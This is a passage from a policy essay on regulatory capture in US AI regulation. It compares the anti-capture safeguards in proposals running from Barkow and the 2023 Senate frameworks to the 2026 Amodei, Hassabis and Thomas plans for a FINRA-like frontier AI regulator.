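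Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. But the articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international summits, so they provide little evidence about American agencies.

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them. Some scholars worry that companies use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material. The best data on what reaches US regulators comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues. They collected the responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. After setting aside very short submissions and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments, and they used language models to help identify and classify the sources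 each one cited.

In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses were no more likely than the other organisations to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

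This is mildly encouraging for existing agencies, which received all of these comments, but citation counts don't measure influence. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that agencies respond disproportionately to well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, whatever they cite. Companies may also put less effort into written comments because they have better ways to reach officials. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual firms did, so some of the industry's best evidence may have come through the associations.

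*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) offers arguments rather than measurements about whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing would need a dedicated agency, along with eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before release, all of which would take months if not years to establish. At worst, licensing would burden developers with fewer resources, impede safety research and consolidate the market around a handful of rich companies. Many of the same concerns apply to disclosure, registration and auditing.

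The delay matters for capture because a new agency under pressure to start work would have no tests of its own, and the labs' existing tests would be the obvious ones to borrow. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that large companies might want the agency to borrow them, because turning their current practices into law would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

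Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025, abstract reproduced on Longterm Wiki) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. The technology is complex and changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to worry about any AI regulator, but they don't favour the FTC over a dedicated agency, because FTC officials would probably know less about AI than a dedicated agency's staff.

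In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang criticises people who point out the failings of AI companies and then assume that government would do better. Zhang wants policymakers to compare real institutions. By the same standard, anyone who rejects a new agency because companies might capture it needs to show that the likely alternative is better, and in 2026 that alternative was often the White House.

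### What happens without an agency

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It cited national security risks. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

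That same month, Trump issued a scaled-back version of the executive order on voluntary testing that he had earlier withheld. Koonin notes in a Hoover Institution paper that the order explicitly ruled out being read as authorising mandatory licensing. The administration thus formally rejected licensing in the same month that Anthropic in effect needed its permission to offer a product.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. An agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments and give reasons that a court can review. When officials settle a restriction in private talks with a company, outsiders may never learn what the company offered in return, and the president can reverse the decision at any time.

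Informal decisions change who has influence. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but very few people can get the president on the phone. Zuckerberg discussed the planned AI regulator with Trump in August, which the founder of a ten-person start-up could not have done. Informal decisions also leave few records, so researchers could not study them as Tran and colleagues studied public comments. None of this proves that Anthropic or OpenAI captured anyone in June, when the government was restricting them. But a company restricted this way has a strong reason to seek the president's favour.

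*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an agency can keep political leaders from receiving or acting on information that an outside party supplies. Legislators may therefore create agencies partly to guard against the capture of elected officials. This protection would be weaker if the president could dismiss the agency's head for refusing a favour.

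Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare the government's reliance on old laws to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. It would also promote competition and protect personal data, because AI developers depend on markets such as cloud computing, search and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. The agency would therefore deal with several industries, including app developers, advertisers and cloud companies, which would often disagree. That breadth would give it some protection against capture, but the protection would be limited because Google and Microsoft are powerful in several of these markets at once.

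Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The article, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any law would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants to regulate lightly. Light rules appeal to people worried about capture because a government that cannot keep companies out of a market has less to offer the companies already in it. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the industry wanted weak rules. A light-touch statute would also leave the president's export controls in place unless Congress limited them separately, and the labs would still have to bargain with the White House.

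## Which safeguards against capture did the proposals offer?

Proposals for AI regulation often deal with capture in a sentence or two. *Insulating Agencies*, by the legal scholar Rachel Barkow (2010), gives a much fuller list of remedies. Barkow thought lawyers focused too much on one safeguard, a rule that stops the president from dismissing an agency's head without good cause. Even with that rule, an industry can still sue the agency, lobby the legislators who set its budget, offer its officials jobs and keep information from them.

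### Barkow's safeguards

Barkow first considered how an agency is funded. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, said Congress constantly threatened to cut the SEC's budget if it pursued aggressive rules. An agency that charges mandatory fees to the firms it regulates, as the Federal Reserve does with banks, avoids this threat. But fees cause trouble if firms can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, two federal banking regulators were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, and an institution could switch between them fairly easily. Both tried to attract institutions by overriding state consumer-protection laws.

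Limits on where officials can work after leaving office address the revolving door. A member of the Federal Reserve Board who leaves before the end of a term cannot work for a member bank for two years. Barkow admitted that a ban of a year or two only weakens the temptation, and that a stricter one may put off the experts an agency needs, which would be a serious problem in AI. Higher pay can make up for some of the lost job prospects.

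If the law requires an agency's leaders to know the subject, the president has less room to appoint loyalists, though he can usually find an expert who agrees with him. An agency with a research staff and the power to demand documents depends less on what companies choose to tell it. Neither measure does much about experts who have absorbed the industry's outlook.

Barkow's outside checks include other federal agencies and the states. Most state attorneys general are elected, and some will always belong to the party out of the White House. New York's attorney general pursued securities industry abuses that the SEC had left alone. But Barkow recommended state enforcement to remedy weak enforcement. A state attorney general can sue a lab that a captured agency has let off, but cannot give a start-up a licence that the agency has refused. State enforcement therefore guards against the kind of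 capture that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, but does little about the kind that Ng and Gurley described.

Barkow was also writing about agencies pressured from only one side, and noted that disputes between powerful interests might need different designs. AI regulation in 2026 is partly such a dispute, because Meta and several investors oppose rules that Anthropic supports.

In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, Nicholas Bagley admired her list but warned that even a well-designed agency could eventually be captured. Congress rarely repairs a captured agency, he wrote, because voters hardly notice and the industry fights back. He wanted a separate body inside the executive branch to investigate other agencies for signs of capture.

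Some of these safeguards have weakened since 2010. Mark Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court case Trump v. Slaughter. Separate funding has limits too. Barkow considered the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau an ideal case study in agency design. Drawing its money from the Federal Reserve protected the bureau from Congress, but not from its own director. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

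### The proposals of 2023

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. Hawley had said at the May hearing that agencies usually get captured, and he now supported a licensing body with some protection against that. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to prevent both capture and the revolving door.

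The framework also dealt with the information problem. The body could audit companies seeking a licence, and it would run a public database of models and serious incidents. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models. Others could still act if the body was too lenient with a company. People harmed by AI could sue, as Hawley had wanted in May, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law.

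The framework did not specify how the body would be funded or how long its staff would have to wait before joining a lab. It also had no exemption for small developers. A start-up with a model as capable as GPT-4 would have needed a licence, like OpenAI, so the framework did much more to stop the body from becoming lenient than to keep the market open.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham took almost the opposite approach in a bill they introduced that July, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*. Graham's office described an independent, bipartisan commission that would police the biggest technology platforms, such as Facebook, Google and Amazon. According to the Milken Institute, only "dominant" platforms would need a licence, and the bill defined dominance by a combination of annual sales and monthly American users. The licence could hardly shut out newcomers,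 because a company would need one only after it had become very large. A platform that repeatedly broke the law could lose its licence.

The commission would have shared enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department, so a company would have had to win over three bodies instead of one. But Barkow expected federal agencies to eventually follow the president's priorities, so she preferred to involve the states as well. The bill, like Ng's rules based on an application's reach, would have missed a dangerous model that nobody had released yet.

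The most detailed academic proposal of that summer was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues. They proposed safety standards, a requirement that frontier developers register with and report to the government, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. They named regulatory capture and the centralisation of power as risks of their scheme. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all of which would have come under the rules.

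Critics could reasonably call this agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned most. The people doing it at least worked in the open, listed their employers and admitted the danger. The reporting duty would have helped officials find out what the labs were building, and the proposed standards included outside scrutiny of models. How far an agency could trust that scrutiny would depend on who chose and paid the reviewers.

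### Competing private certifiers

Another proposed safeguard against capture is to have several regulators instead of one. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure the companies achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

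Competition among regulators could protect newcomers, because a start-up that one regulator treated unfairly could go to another. Incumbents would have to capture every regulator to keep newcomers out of the market. Regulators would also have a reason to find cheaper tests, which would attract customers.

But the easiest way to make a test cheaper is to make it less thorough. The companies would choose and pay the people who judged them, just as institutions chose between the two banking regulators before 2008. The government could prevent lax testing only if it could tell an efficient regulator from a lenient one. When failures are common, officials can do this by comparing accident rates. It is much harder for the risks that Altman and Amodei emphasise, since a lenient regulator could have a perfect record until the first catastrophe.

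Dean Ball proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. A start-up could release a model without seeking permission, but it would face legal risks that certified rivals did not.

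Ball would let the government withdraw a private body's authority if, for example, it ignored developers' violations of its rules. The developers it had certified would then need another certifier to keep their legal protection, so a careful developer would have some reason to avoid a careless certifier. But the developers that chose not to seek certification might be those with the most dangerous models, and officials would learn little about them.

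### The plans of June and July 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 offers a government review that companies can decline, so the order cannot keep newcomers out of the market, and there is no licence for incumbents to influence. But officials have to depend on what companies volunteer. The order also did not stop the government from restricting Anthropic through export controls that same month.

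Amodei asked for much more in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared frontier models to aircraft and took the FAA as his model. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that speeds up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas.

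Limiting the power to four dangers is a real safeguard, because it rules out the economic grounds on which the Civil Aeronautics Board rejected airlines. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but did not say what form it would take.

The essay gave no figure for the computing threshold. Thomas reports that the white paper Anthropic published that month used a combination of company-level financial tests. Such tests would spare most start-ups. Amodei left open whether a government agency or authorised private organisations would do the testing. If the labs could choose between private testers, his plan would have the same weakness as Hadfield and Clark's. A government agency would need enough of its own experts to avoid relying on the labs' staff the way the FAA had relied on Boeing's.

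Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It called for a new standards body under federal oversight, although Google had opposed a "Department of AI" in 2023. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American securities brokers. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of its money would come from the industry, because it would have to hire leading specialists and pay for large amounts of computing.

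The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass review before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Models below the thresholds, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, but open models above them could be covered.

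Open-source representatives on the board would answer part of Gurley's complaint, since the developers most worried about exclusion would see draft rules early and could object. But Hassabis did not say how many seats these representatives would get or who would choose them. He would also let the standards body set the threshold, so if the labs dominated the board, they could lower it whenever a smaller competitor came close.

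Hassabis expected the labs to help write the tests at first. Later the body would develop "held-out" tests, which the labs could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass. This would reduce the labs' information advantage if the people who wrote the tests kept them secret. A regulator's secrets can leak when its staff leave for the firms it oversees. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits a regulator planned to inspect. Some of the information came from an employee KPMG had hired from the regulator. A lab could learn a good deal about the held-out tests in the same way, yet Hassabis's essay proposes no rule on when the body's staff may join a lab.

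Hassabis suggested that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. This role would make capture more valuable. Safety might require a slowdown, but the slowdown would also be an arrangement among competitors, run by a body that they mostly paid for.

### The FINRA model and its critics

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision. Brokerage firms must belong to it, and its rules have the force of law. The SEC can change or abolish those rules, and firms can appeal against FINRA's decisions, first to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, notes that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

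FINRA's main protection against capture is its board, which seats 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. These safeguards do not guarantee vigilance. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA and its predecessor had missed chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite several warnings.

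Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy had doubts about the funding in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology on AI. The three argued that companies paying for their own evaluation resembled the credit-rating system before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. They also reported worries about "composition drift", in which public governors develop conflicts of interest of their own and the board gradually changes its priorities.

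They proposed separating three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. Only non-industry money would pay for defining what counts as safe. The labs would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and research institutions and public-interest groups would do the evaluations. The labs would also have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

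This would make it harder for a lab to buy a convenient definition of safety. But if the non-industry money comes from Congress, the labs' lobbyists can try to have it cut, as happened to Levitt's SEC. The separation also does not stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at the labs. Nguyen and colleagues wanted stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to deal with that.

Thomas was willing to have industry provide the funding, but proposed raising it through a levy on companies that provide computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single lab could threaten to withhold its share. He would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. He would also let the supervising agency set the membership threshold, because incumbents would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The threshold would start at 10^26 arithmetic operations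 in training, which only a handful of models exceed.

Thomas's method of choosing the independent governors is less convincing. A candidate would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independent ones. This should produce people whom the industry respects, but it also lets the labs block anyone they expect to be troublesome. Companies that deploy open-weight models would have no part in the organisation and would follow rules from the supervising agency. They would avoid rules written by their competitors, but would not get the say that Hassabis offered the open-source side.

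The table compares the main plans. A dash means that the plan (for Warren and Graham's, the sponsors' summary) does not settle the point.

| Plan | Funding | Limits on the regulator | Outside checks | Relief for smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | – | Strong conflict-of-interest rules | Private lawsuits, public database, possibly state attorneys general | – |
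| Warren and Graham, 2023 | – | Bipartisan commission | FTC and Justice Department | Only dominant platforms need a licence |
| Hadfield and Clark, 2023 | Fees from AI companies | Government can withdraw a private regulator's licence | Rival regulators | Choice of regulator |
| Amodei, 2026 | – | Power to block covers four dangers only | Third-party testing | Computing threshold |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Mostly industry | Board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives | Federal oversight, outside auditors | Non-frontier models exempt |
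| Thomas, 2026 | Levy on computing providers | Majority of independent governors | Supervising agency and courts | Computing threshold set by the supervising agency |

Some critics reject the FINRA model outright. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The courts have not gone that far, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that wanted to ban a model would probably face a similar challenge. Thomas tried to avoid the problem by requiring government approval for every rule and giving the supervising agency its own enforcement powers. These provisions make the scheme easier to defend in court but give the president, who controls the supervising agency, more influence over a body meant to be independent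 of him.

### How far the White House plan got

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. Claims Journal's version, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, which, as Fortune noted, has explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory bodies. But the SEC has no expertise in testing models for cyber or biological dangers.

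Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Claims Journal added that nobody outside the administration knew which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. Barkow's safeguards depend on those details. In August Trump and Zuckerberg discussed the plan by phone, and on 3 September the Washington Examiner still described the administration as "reportedly considering" it. Hassabis had wanted a standards body operating before the end of the year, but by December Congress had passed no law to create one.

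Thomas suggested that the administration could start without Congress. The president would use the Defense Production Act, which allows exemptions from antitrust rules for some voluntary agreements, to let the labs form a provisional body. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed its standards. Thomas expected developers to join early because they could shape norms that would probably last. But the labs would then be in charge of the rules before a supervising agency or a majority of independent governors was in place.
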